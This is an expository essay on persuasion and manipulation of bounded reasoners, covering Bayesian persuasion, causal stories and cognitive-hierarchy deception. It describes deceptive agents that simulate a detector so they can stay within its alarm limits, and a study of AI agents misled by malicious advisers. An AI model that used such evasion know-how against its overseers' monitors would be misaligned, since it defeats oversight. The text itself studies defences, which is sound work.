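If nobody displayed a certificate, diners would expect the average score of 3, so the owners with a 4 or a 5 would gain by displaying theirs. Diners would then infer that the other restaurants had scored 3 or less, with an average of 2. The owners with a 3 would then display their certificates too, which would lower the average of the rest to 1.5, and the owners with a 2 would follow. In the end, diners would take a missing certificate to mean a score of 1.

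Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process *unravelling*. *Signaling Games* (2007) extends it to vague claims, which the receiver should treat like silence. If an owner could prove only that his score was "at least 2", diners should assume it was exactly 2, since an owner with a 3 would have said so. When everyone wants to seem good, unravelling works even if senders can't prove an upper limit, as with a pianist who can show that she plays at least this well but can't prove that she doesn't play better.

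The owners all want the highest price whatever their score, so diners would ignore scores that owners merely told them. The certificates solve this problem without making the owners any more honest. But the argument needs several assumptions:

- The sender can't forge or misstate anything.
- He has the proof and can show it at no cost, and the receiver knows this.
- He always wants the receiver to think more highly of what he is offering, and the receiver knows it.
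- Both sides rank the possibilities in the same order, and the receiver responds more favourably to better ones.
- The receiver assumes the worst when the sender is silent, and the sender expects her to.

If the receiver can't be sure that the sender has any proof, the sender can hide bad news. Suppose inspectors have visited only half the restaurants, and the other half would have the same mix of scores. Owners with a 1 or a 2 can now pass for owners who have no certificate. Diners who see an empty window should expect a score of about 2.6, so an owner with a 2 hides his certificate and an owner with a 3 still shows it. Diners are right on average about the restaurants with empty windows, but those who eat at one that scored a 1 expect far too much.

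Silence is also hard to interpret if the two sides don't share a ranking of the possible answers. A candidate for office who won't say whether she goes to church may expect either answer to lose her votes, so voters can't infer the answer from her refusal. A receiver can draw the sceptical inference only if she knows which answer the sender would have been glad to give.

### The prosecutor and the judge

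Unlike an owner who already has a bad certificate, a sender who chooses which tests to run can decide what evidence will exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

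The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. A perfect investigation gives him 30 convictions for every 100 defendants.

The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this implicates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A report of "guilty" therefore brings the judge's credence in guilt to 50%, and she convicts all 60. She knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent, but the prosecutor could make her strictly prefer to convict by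 implicating 29 innocent defendants instead of 30.

He can't get more convictions than this. If he implicated a 31st innocent defendant, "guilty" would bring her credence to just under 50%, and she would acquit everybody.

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. It doesn't help her because a "guilty" result leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and after an "innocent" result she acquits, as she would have done anyway.

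If the prior is p and the judge needs a credence of t to convict, the prosecutor can win convictions in a fraction p/t of cases, provided p is below t. A more demanding judge is therefore harder to exploit. Robertson considers a loss-averse judge who counts a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to her, a wrongful acquittal 0 and a wrongful conviction −2. She then needs a credence of 75% to convict, and the prosecutor can win only 40 convictions, 10 of them wrongful.

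The prosecutor must also know what the judge believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows the prior probability of guilt, but an inexperienced prosecutor doesn't. If he designs his investigation for a prior of 30% and the judge knows the true figure is 25%, a report of "guilty" raises her credence in guilt to only about 44%, and he gets no convictions.

The prosecutor's promise to report the result honestly also matters. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders who can keep such a promise only some of the time. Suppose the judge knows there is a 20% chance, whether or not the defendant is guilty, that the prosecutor can replace the result with any result he likes. He can still get 60 convictions, but he must order a more accurate investigation, which implicates 2/7 of innocent people instead of 3/7. If the chance of interference is above 3/7, even a perfect investigation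 can't make a "guilty" report credible, and the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor therefore benefits from rules that prevent him from cheating.

### Why the average credence cannot move

The judge ends up with a credence of 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and a credence of 0 in the other 40. The average is 30%, the same as her prior. This holds for any evidence that a Bayesian interprets correctly, because the average of her possible new credences, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is, must equal her old one:

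P(H) = Σ P(E) × P(H | E), summed over every possible result E.

Each term on the right is the probability that H is true and the result is E, and together they cover every way H can be true. If a reasoner expected tomorrow's evidence to raise her credence on average, she would have a reason to raise it today.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule restricts the adversary only by requiring the reasoner's possible credences after an investigation to average to her prior. For any spread of credences that meets this condition, there is an investigation that produces it. An adversary who is free to choose the investigation can therefore decide how far and how often her credence will move, but can't move it in his favour on average.

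The prosecutor gains from spreading out the judge's credence because her verdict changes abruptly at 50%. He raises her credence just enough to change the verdict, since making her more certain would mean convicting less often. If she imposed a fine in proportion to her credence in guilt, the average fine would be the same for every investigation, and a prosecutor who cared only about the size of the fine would gain nothing by choosing one investigation over another.

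The average also combines guilty and innocent defendants. For innocent defendants alone, the judge's average credence in guilt falls from 30% to about 21%, while for guilty defendants it rises to 50%. Even this self-serving investigation therefore moves her towards the truth on average, though she still convicts 30 innocent people.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian should never expect free evidence to make her decisions worse. Suppose she would choose action A before seeing the evidence. After each possible result, she can keep A or switch to an action that now looks better, so by her own estimate her choice is always at least as good as A. Because her possible new credences average to her old ones, always keeping A has the same expected value as choosing A without looking. The option to switch can raise that value but not lower it.

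The prosecutor's investigation shows how little the theorem guarantees. The judge expects to be right in 70 cases whether or not she looks at his evidence, so on average the evidence neither harms nor helps her. The theorem also doesn't protect her in every case, since she convicts 30 innocent people she would have acquitted if she had ignored him.

Dorst points out in *Evidence* that the result leaves aside the resources needed to obtain the evidence, the risk of misusing it, and any changes it causes in what the reasoner values. The first two matter more to a bounded reasoner, who may misread a file that a lawyer has padded to make it hard to read correctly.

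The theorem also assumes that the reasoner's plan to use the evidence doesn't change the evidence. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives a decision maker her own unbiased signal besides the expert's advice. With quadratic losses, the expert's messages may then become less informative. Using the signal can't hurt the decision maker if the advice stays the same, but she may end up worse off if the expert knows she has it.

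Good's proof requires the reasoner to be certain what her evidence supports, even when nobody is reacting to her. Dorst's 2016 draft of the same paper gives a case, adapted from Williamson, in which she isn't certain. Someone randomly sets the single hand of a clock without numerals to one of twelve positions. After a person glimpses the clock, her evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in the hand's true position and 1/3 in each of the two neighbouring positions.

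Suppose the hand is at 2. Her evidence leaves 1, 2 and 3 open, so it makes an odd number 2/3 likely. If the hand is at 3, her evidence makes an even number 2/3 likely. Before she looks, she can know that she will favour the wrong answer wherever the hand is, and that if someone then offers her a one-dollar bet at even odds on either "odd" or "even", she will take the wrong bet and lose a dollar. Without the glimpse, she could have declined both bets and lost nothing.

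If she knew which three positions her evidence left open, she could infer that the hand was on the middle one. So the case works only if she is unsure what her evidence supports, which Good's proof rules out.

Dorst uses the clock case as a reductio against any theory of rationality that tells people to follow evidence they know will mislead them. He proposes a principle called Trust, on which someone who learns that her evidence supports a claim to at least a given degree should be at least that confident in it. Trust allows some uncertainty about what the evidence supports but rules out the clock case as described. He proves that, in a wide class of models, free evidence is always worth having exactly when a version of Trust that also covers evidence better than one's own holds. He conjectures that this is true in general.

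The disagreement is about what to call rational, and a person with imperfect eyesight might make the clock mistake however it is resolved. An adversary who knew how she misjudged clocks could take a dollar from her each time she glimpsed one, without lying or hiding anything. If she knew this too, she could decide before looking to bet against her first impression, just as the pilot plans to discount her own calculation at high altitude.

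### Knowledge of the strategy and intelligence

The judge in the prosecutor example has little to calculate, but she must know how the prosecutor chose his evidence. Suppose she wrongly believes that his investigation is honest and perfectly accurate. He can then order an investigation that reports "guilty" for everyone, and she will convict all 100 defendants although only 30 are guilty.

| Investigation | What the judge believes about it | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
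|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 70 |
| Reports "guilty" only for the guilty | The truth | 30 | 100 |
| Reports "guilty" for all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | The truth | 60 | 70 |
| Reports "guilty" for everyone | The truth | 0 | 70 |
| Reports "guilty" for everyone | That it is perfectly accurate | 100 | 30 |

In the last two rows, the judges see the same reports and both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the one who knows the prosecutor's strategy gets 40 more verdicts right. A cleverer judge with the same false belief as the other would do no better, because the mistake is in the probability she assigns to a "guilty" report when the defendant is innocent. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, since it assumes she interprets the evidence correctly.

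Intelligence could help the judge discover the strategy. If the investigation were accurate, "guilty" reports should come in about 30% of cases, and the chance of ten in a row would be about 6 in a million. A judge who kept count would soon become suspicious. A prosecutor who expected her to keep count would have to report "guilty" only 30% of the time, which would give him no more convictions than an accurate investigation. An adversary who wanted her to make mistakes could still mislead her at that rate. In 100 cases, he could implicate 30 innocent people and clear all 30 guilty ones, and she would be right in only 40.

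In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers persuaders who believe their conclusion but deliberately leave out true evidence that might turn the listener against it. He counts this as manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect it. Jurors, for example, have a reason to expect it because courts tell them that rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and shoppers do because they know that a salesman is paid to sell. Listeners who know they aren't getting the full story can look for other sources.

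Breakey adds that this kind of manipulation wouldn't work if the listener understood what was happening. This is true of the investigation that always reports "guilty", since a judge who understands it convicts no one. But when the investigation implicates 3/7 of the innocent, a judge who knows everything about it except who is guilty still convicts 60 people. Her knowledge keeps her from doing worse than she would with no evidence, but it doesn't force the prosecutor to give her anything useful.

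The judge doesn't need to know the prosecutor's exact strategy to have this protection. If an investigation implicates everyone who is guilty, she should convict on a "guilty" report only if it also implicates no more than 3/7 of the innocent. If she knew only that it implicates more than half of the innocent, she would acquit every defendant and so avoid all wrongful convictions.

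## What changes when the reasoner cannot model the adversary?

The judge who mistook a rigged investigation for an accurate one was wrong about how the prosecutor produced his evidence. A reasoner can also misjudge what a speaker wants, accept an explanation that someone constructed to fit the data, or stop inquiring too early. Worst of all, it may face an opponent whose plans it cannot represent.

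### Misjudging what the speaker wants

A drug company pays an investigator to test a drug on ten patients, and he truthfully reports that some improved. Suppose he could instead have said "most improved" or "most did not improve", and his listener beforehand considered every number of improved patients from 0 to 10 equally likely. If she thinks he wants to inform her, she will infer that exactly five improved, because he would have said "most improved" for six or more and "most did not improve" for four or fewer. If she thinks he wants to sell the drug, she will expect him to say "most improved" whenever that is true and "some improved" for anything from one to five, so her best estimate will be three.

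The suspicious listener's estimate has dropped from five to three after a statement in the drug's favour. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains it by modelling a speaker who wants to give the listener true beliefs but also, with a weight of β, to persuade her. If β is above zero, he makes the strongest favourable claim he can without saying something false, so a weak claim suggests that the truth is unfavourable. The listener discounts what he says according to the β she suspects.

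*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which false claims were no more persuasive than true but one-sided ones. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of Bayesian listeners facing speakers who select facts in this way. Credulous listeners, who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners, who allowed for bias, recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade. They did this by considering what else the speaker could have said, as the suspicious listener did with the drug.

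Vigilance made listeners slower to reach the truth. If a listener thinks the investigator is equally likely to be honest or a salesman, she should estimate after hearing "some improved" that about 3.3 patients improved. When he is honest and five patients improved, she needs more reports to learn what a credulous listener inferred from one.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) gives this some support. In two online experiments with 626 and 555 Americans, people discounted financial, property and medical advice when a selfish speaker would gain from manipulating them. They trusted the speaker more when he shared their pay-offs, as a rational model predicted. But they had some idea of the speaker's incentives, which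 a reasoner facing an unfamiliar adversary may lack.

A reasoner may also fail to use judgments it could easily make. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave six AI models good or malicious advice while they shopped online, navigated websites and merged code. Asked separately to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, the models gave the malicious ones an average of −0.47 and the good ones 0.54. Malicious advisers still misled them. In the paper's remedy, the model rates each recommended action without seeing the adviser's argument, chooses an action of its own, and keeps a running estimate of the adviser's good will. If the two actions differ, it takes the adviser's only when it trusts the adviser more than itself. This improved performance under malicious advice by 36.4% on average but reduced it by 17.2% under good advice.

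The paper's update rule shows how a good adviser loses influence. If a model starts with a trust of 0.5 in the adviser and 0.8 in itself, and gives every recommendation the average rating for good advice, it will not prefer the adviser's choice to its own until the sixth recommendation.

Speakers can also manufacture evidence about their motives. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) describes a banker who contradicts the image his bank has always projected. One listener believes him because he seems to be speaking against the bank's interest. A more strategic listener considers the time, effort and reputation he gave up to do this and concludes that he must have a lot to gain, though she would conclude the same about a banker who was simply being frank.

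### Accepting someone else's explanation

The entrepreneur in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example persuaded an investor who preferred whichever explanation made the data more probable. Relying on that rule becomes more dangerous as the record of data gets longer.

Suppose a fund lost money in each of its first five years and made money in each of the next five. An investor thinks every year is a coin toss, so she gives the fund a 50% chance of a profit next year and would have given that exact record a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The manager tells her that the fund was bound to lose through year five and has been bound to win since. His story gives the record a probability of 1, about a thousand times higher than hers, so she adopts it. Her forecast rises from 50% to near certainty without any new data.

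She should have asked how much credence the story would have deserved before she saw the record. There are 1,024 possible ten-year records, and the manager could have composed a story to fit any of them perfectly. If she divides her credence in such stories equally among the records, the story for each record gets 1/1,024 of it, which exactly cancels that story's advantage in fit.

Simple stories may deserve more than an equal share of her prior credence. Suppose she began with a 1% credence that the fund's results followed a fixed pattern with at most one change of direction. There are 20 such patterns over ten years, so each gets 0.05%. After seeing the record, she should give the manager's pattern a credence of about 34%, which makes her forecast for next year about 67%. A bounded reasoner will seldom have such a prior, because she hasn't thought of the story until the manager tells it.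 By then she knows the record and can't easily judge how plausible the story would have seemed without it.

An explanation that fits the evidence better doesn't always help the persuader. Schwartzstein and Sunderam hold the receiver's prior beliefs fixed, so Bayes' rule limits how far an explanation can move them. Suppose the investor has a 20% credence that the manager is skilled. If she accepts an explanation that gives his record a probability of 50%, her credence can at most double (1/0.5), to 40%. If the explanation made the record certain, the record wouldn't change her credence at all. Her forecast for the fund jumped despite the perfect fit only because the explanation also made future profits certain.

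A persuader therefore wants a story that fits the evidence a little better than the receiver's own, and he has the most room to mislead her when her story fits badly. Even a true story can fit badly. An investor who correctly believes that each year's result is a coin toss is always exposed, because her belief gives every ten-year record a probability of about 0.001.

Some evidence suggests that people choose explanations in this way. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) cites experiments by Aina and Schneider in which many people relied only on the model that fitted best. Once people believe a story, it may also be harder to correct than a number. In online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs after a correction, but false stories still had a substantial effect.

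### Correlation and the missing variable

Burkovskaya and Starkov study a persuader who chooses which variables the receiver learns about and proposes a causal story connecting them. He can't misstate the data, and he can't exploit small samples because the receiver sees exactly how the variables she knows about vary together.

A naive receiver accepts any causal story that is consistent with the data. If union members earn more than other workers, a union can convince her that joining would raise her wages. A sophisticated receiver accepts that claim only if the data rule out every rival story. Here they don't, because high earners may be more likely to join. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that the sophisticated receiver has one firm protection, which is that if wages really affect membership, no selection of variables will convince her that membership affects wages.

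A reasoner can still mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose an MBA does not raise earnings, but ability and social skills make people more likely both to take the degree and to earn more. Experience also raises earnings, and it is unrelated to who takes an MBA. A business school tells an employee about the degree, earnings and experience, but not about ability or social skills. She sees that experience and the degree are unrelated in the whole population but related among people who earn the same.

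This pattern rules out the idea that high earnings lead people to take the degree. If they did, experience would lead to more degrees by raising earnings, and experience and degrees would be correlated in the whole population. Only one explanation using these three variables fits the pattern, which is that experience and the degree both raise earnings. The sophisticated employee accepts this explanation, although half of it is false.

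Her mistake was to consider only the variables she had heard of. If she had allowed for an unknown common cause, she could have concluded from the data that earnings don't lead to the degree, but not that the degree raises earnings.

Her employer, who doesn't want to pay for a useless degree, now tries to correct her. He tells her about ability, but among people of equal ability, those with degrees still earn more, because social skills affect both degrees and earnings. To convince her that the degree doesn't raise earnings, he must reveal every common cause, and there may be many. The school needed to reveal only one extra variable. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's model, a persuader who wants to establish a causal link often needs to reveal no more than two extra variables.

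### Shortcuts that others can exploit

Someone who looked for unknown common causes behind every claim would never finish. In the 2022 lecture *Hostile Epistemology*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen infers from such limits that no finite agent can be epistemically invulnerable. There are far more questions than anyone can investigate, so a person has to drop most of them early, and she can't fully investigate each one to decide whether it deserves investigation. She therefore needs a rough signal for when to stop, which Nguyen calls a "thought-terminating heuristic". Any such signal will sometimes be wrong, and anyone who can produce it at will can make her stop where it suits them.

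Nguyen thinks many people use the feeling of clarity as this signal. When people understand a subject, its parts seem to fit together, they can move easily between them, and they can see where new facts belong. The feeling often accompanies real understanding, so relying on it is reasonable. But someone who doesn't care about accuracy can design a set of beliefs purely to produce the feeling. When Nguyen begged his mother for fast food as a child, she told him that its makers could make it tastier than her food because they didn't have to make it nutritious. He says a conspiracy theory can similarly be more satisfying than an honest explanation because its makers don't have to make it accurate.

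A limited agent can tolerate mistakes if it discovers and corrects them later. A manipulator would therefore want to give the agent beliefs that discredit anyone likely to point out the mistakes, as in an echo chamber, where members distrust all outsiders. In *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) argue that some bodies of testimony can stop even a Bayesian from learning, despite safeguards meant to promote good practice.

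Exploitation can be unintentional. For example, a snack company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may exploit a weakness for sugar without knowing it. Nguyen suggests that a university's single formula for "student success" can have a similar effect, because it makes complicated goals feel clear. He offers this approach as a counterweight to "vice epistemology", which explains false beliefs by faults of character such as gullibility.

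Nguyen's general argument is stronger than his claim about clarity. He supports that claim with cases in which people accepted conspiracy theories or crude metrics without enough scrutiny, but they may have done so because they trusted the source. He says it doesn't much matter whether he has identified the right signal, since any other signal could also be abused.

He recommends distrusting ideas that are too satisfying, though he admits such rules only work for a limited time. When buying spirits, he assumes the bottle with the better label contains the worse drink. If enough customers did this, marketers would switch to plain labels. He compares a limited reasoner to a fighter who exposes one part of the body whenever he moves his shield to cover another.

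A reasoner could make her stopping rule harder to exploit by re-examining some settled beliefs at random. If she re-examines one in twenty, however clear they seem, an adversary who has planted ten false beliefs faces a 40% chance that she will re-examine at least one of them. This helps only if she can then find evidence against it.

### Opponents who think a level deeper

A reasoner's way of modelling other people can also be a weakness. *Depth of mentalising* is the number of layers of "I think that you think" that an agent can represent. In the standard hierarchy, agents at level −1 react to events without modelling anyone, and agents at level 0 and above assume that others are one level below them.

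An agent at level 0 therefore has only level −1 agents on its list of possible opponents. It gives a level 1 opponent zero credence, and Bayes' rule can't raise a credence from zero, whatever the opponent does. To add that opponent to its list, the agent would need a model of someone who has a complete model of the agent, including the list. The agent could avoid this problem by moving up a level, but it then couldn't model an opponent one level deeper.

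In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulate the effect in a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

The level 0 receiver knows of two kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other is greedy and starts near zero, raising its offer after each refusal until it reaches its limit. The receiver's best strategy is to refuse low offers from a greedy sender and accept any offer from a random one, since refusing would not change a random sender's next offer.

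A level 1 sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the receiver would not expect from a greedy sender. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting offers even after they fall sharply. In the simulations, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how greedy the sender was.

A human receiver would probably become suspicious, because a random sender has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of making eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less. But the simulated receiver only compares the senders on its list, and "random" remains the best match. A random sender is as likely to produce this particular sequence of low offers as any other sequence.

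*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) applies a similar idea to misinformation. This work in progress models listeners who can hold only a limited number of layers of reasoning in working memory.

### Noticing a mismatch without explaining it

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require the receiver to understand the deeper sender. They call it ℵ-IPOMDP, because it adds an alarm to the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of agents that plan while reasoning about each other. The receiver still looks for the best explanation on its list, but it also checks whether any of them is good enough.

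The receiver first simulates many games against each kind of sender it knows, to estimate the range of offers and earnings to expect from each. After every round, it compares the real game with these predictions. It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and checks whether the result is typical of the simulated sequences. A sender who repeats the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings are within the expected range. If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

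When the receiver has ruled out every kind of sender it can model, it knows that it faces one it can't. It stops acting on its beliefs about the sender and refuses every further offer, even though this costs the receiver money too. The sender, which reasons more deeply, can predict this reaction, so it has a reason not to provoke it.

With this defence, the deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give away more. At one setting of the two tests, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The greediest sender would bargain only when the tests were lenient. The defence made the game fairer but did not always raise the receiver's earnings, and some settings cut them by more than half.

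The second game is *zero-sum*, meaning whatever one player gains, the other loses. One player chooses a row and the other a column from one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which table applies. A level 1 row player can bluff by choosing as if the other table applied. This fools a level 0 column player, and the average gap between them was 7 points. A level 2 column player sees through the bluff and takes 2 points from the row player each time.

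Alon and colleagues then gave the bluffing row player the alarm. The row player detected that its opponent wasn't behaving like a level 0 player and switched to its *minimax strategy*, the one with the best worst-case result. Both players then scored 0. In this game, the minimax strategy is to choose honestly, which guarantees the row player at least 0 however deeply its opponent reasons.

### False alarms and excessive suspicion

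Real random senders sometimes make unlikely sequences of offers, and when the tests were strict, the receiver mistook them for deceivers and refused money. A random offer is worth half a unit on average, so a false alarm after the third round costs the receiver about 4.5 of the 6 units it could expect from the whole game. Alon and colleagues found no single setting that was best against a random sender and against both of the deceptive senders they tested.

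An alarm of this kind can make a simple agent behave as if it were paranoid. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes how reasoning too deeply can have the same effect. Its simulated agents deceived others and resisted deception well when their depth of reasoning suited their partner's. An agent that reasoned too deeply for a simple partner came to believe that the partner was maliciously trying to trick it, and so it lost money. This happened only when the agent thought its partner's actions were intentional. Reasoning more deeply is therefore not a safe general defence for someone who doesn't know how deeply the other party reasons.

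### Can an adversary stay within the test?

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works and can simulate when it will go off. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The deceiver can therefore stay within the alarm's limits, but only by giving up some of its gains.

Suppose a receiver expects a long relationship with a sender and checks her total earnings after 12 rounds. A random sender would give her 6 units on average, and less than about 4.2 only 5% of the time. If she leaves whenever her total is below 4.2, a deceiver who knows this can keep about 1.8 units that a random sender would have given her on average. If she raises the cutoff until she would leave a random sender 30% of the time, the deceiver can keep only about 0.6.

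A longer record limits her loss without raising the false alarm rate. If she checks after 120 rounds and keeps that rate at 5%, the deceiver can still take about 5.7 of the 60 units she expects without being detected, but his gain per round falls from 0.15 to just under 0.05.

This limit depends on which harmless behaviour the deceiver can imitate. Random senders are generous on average, so imitating one costs the deceiver a lot. If the receiver also believed that some honest senders could never afford to offer more than a tenth, a deceiver could imitate one of them and pay her almost nothing.

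The threat to break off relations also works only on someone who wants them to continue. It would not deter a sender who plans to disappear after one large fraud. A rival who would profit from a break between the two parties could provoke one by making an honest sender's offers look suspicious.

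## How should a reasoner respond to an adversary that can predict it?

A deceiver who can predict when an alarm will go off must still give up some gains to avoid setting it off. The "strictly more competent" adversary in Habryka's *Diagonalization* can also predict everything else the reasoner will do. It doesn't need to understand why a message persuades, because it can test messages on its model of the reasoner. If there are too many to try, it can start with one and keep adjusting it.

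A buyer's good record against ordinary salesmen won't protect her from a seller who can test pitches on an accurate model of her. Suppose she resists 99 pitches in 100. If each pitch succeeds or fails independently, a seller who tests 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and he will use only that one on her.

Habryka calls this "diagonalizing" against the weaker agent, a term he traces to Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. Given any list, Cantor constructs a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. A player uses a similar trick when they know what an opponent has predicted and do something else.

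### Why two players can't both do it

Suppose Ann and Ben play rock, paper, scissors, and each perfectly predicts the other's move and plays whatever beats it. If Ann predicts rock, she plays paper. Ben predicts her paper and plays scissors, so Ann's prediction was wrong. The same contradiction follows whichever move Ann predicts, so at most one of them can perfectly predict and beat the other.

The argument works because rock, paper, scissors has no pair of definite moves that are each the best reply to the other. In a zero-sum game that has such a pair, two perfect predictors can each play their move from it, and both are then playing minimax strategies. *Diagonalization* treats rock, paper, scissors as having no equilibrium, but this is true only if the players must choose definite moves. If they can randomise, it is an equilibrium for both to play each move a third of the time.

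Playing that equilibrium is also the weaker player's best defence. Habryka says that someone facing a strictly more competent opponent can do little better than play minimax. How much minimax protects her depends on what the opponent can predict. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent knows exactly how the weaker player chooses her moves but can't foresee chance events.

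| How the weaker player chooses | A best reply | Her average result per round |
|---|---|---|
| A definite move | The move that beats it | −1 |
| At random, but never the same move twice running | Scissors, if she has just played rock | −0.5 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Paper | −0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | Any move | 0 |

People who try to act randomly without a die tend to avoid repeating themselves, which would lose them half a point per round in this game. Someone who rolls a die does better, but only if the roll is private. If the opponent can foresee one roll in ten, her average falls to −0.1, and if he can foresee every roll, it returns to −1.

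Privacy matters in the same way to a buyer who checks a random selection of a car's records, because her choices protect her only if the seller can't foresee them.

### Three steps and three defences

A perfect predictor is an extreme case. A realistic adversary has to learn enough about the reasoner to build a model of it, run the model to get predictions, and search for inputs that reliably produce the behaviour the adversary wants. Habryka gives a defence against each step.

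The reasoner can make it harder for the adversary to find effective inputs by ignoring the channels that the adversary controls most easily. For instance, a general who suspects that the enemy has turned his spies may stop reading their reports. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility doesn't apply here, because the general doesn't know how the enemy chooses what to tell him, and the enemy sends false reports only because the general reads them.

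In a comment on *Diagonalization*, Nesov suggests the less drastic defence of letting suspect information influence one conclusion and nothing else. A newspaper editor who receives an anonymous letter could have an assistant read it and tell her only which of four public archives it points to. However clever the letter is, its author can then only choose which archive she visits.

A reasoner can stop an adversary from building a model of her by removing the adversary from places where it can observe her. This is difficult when she can't tell who the adversary is. Suppose ten of an agency's 1,000 employees are spies, and its screening flags 90% of spies and 5% of everyone else. If the agency dismisses everyone it flags, it will remove nine spies and about 50 innocent people, and one spy will remain.

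Finally, the reasoner can make herself harder to predict by randomising her responses. If she always responds to a message the same way, an adversary needs only one simulation to learn her response. If she randomises, it needs about 385 to estimate her chance of agreeing to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Testing 300 pitches would then take about 115,000 simulations instead of 300. This may deter a human con man who has to rehearse each pitch, but not an adversary that can run simulations with almost no effort.

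Habryka admits his model is crude. It contains only two agents, so it can't include an independent auditor. It also covers only ways to make the adversary less effective, and he thinks learning to reason from first principles is more or less the best strategy in such an environment.

### Longer lists and a dispute about size

A commenter on *Diagonalization* says a reasoner has more than three strategies. Besides blocking information that comes from the adversary, she can keep her own information from it, retaliate, and deny it control over things she cares about. For example, she shouldn't open a joint bank account with it, even if she can predict it as well as it predicts her.

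The same commenter distinguishes minimax randomisation from erratic behaviour, which means acting out of character to surprise the adversary. Erratic behaviour backfires against a perfect predictor, which has foreseen the surprise and may have provoked it for its own purposes. Habryka accepts this point.

The commenter recommends that someone facing an adversary that can predict them do fewer kinds of things. For example, a bank clerk might have a rule that when a customer phones about a transfer, he either takes a message or rings back on the number in the bank's records. A fraudster who predicts him perfectly can still get only one of those two responses. This defence works even if the adversary can predict random choices, such as die rolls, but it assumes that the permitted actions are safe. If the fraudster has taken over the customer's phone line, the clerk who rings back will reach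 the fraudster.

Nesov objects to ranking agents by size, as though larger agents contained smaller ones. Two agents can reason about each other without either containing the other, just as a Python program can print a Java program that prints the Python program. He also points to the halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because someone could write a program that consults the predictor and does the opposite. Yet one can often prove whether a particular program stops.

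In Nesov's usage, an agent diagonalizes a predictor by acting contrary to its prediction, so a weaker party can sometimes diagonalize a stronger one. If a shop told a customer which coat it expected him to buy, he could buy a different one out of spite, however good the shop's computers were. An adversary therefore has to hide its predictions from anyone who would defy them.

Nesov also describes a case where the more capable agent benefits from being predictable. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and not the smaller prize beside it. A player who can work out everything a less capable predictor will do should still keep her own reasoning simple enough for it to follow, because otherwise it may leave the box empty.

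Habryka replies that he didn't mean to rank all agents, and that he wants a word for the broader practice of simulating others to exploit them. His three steps require only that the adversary can predict this reasoner in this situation, so they don't depend on a ranking.

### Refusing to be persuaded

A reasoner can avoid manipulation by ignoring a channel. It can also listen to an argument, find nothing wrong with it, and still not change its mind. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* explains how he came to do this with arguments about ancient history. As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on.

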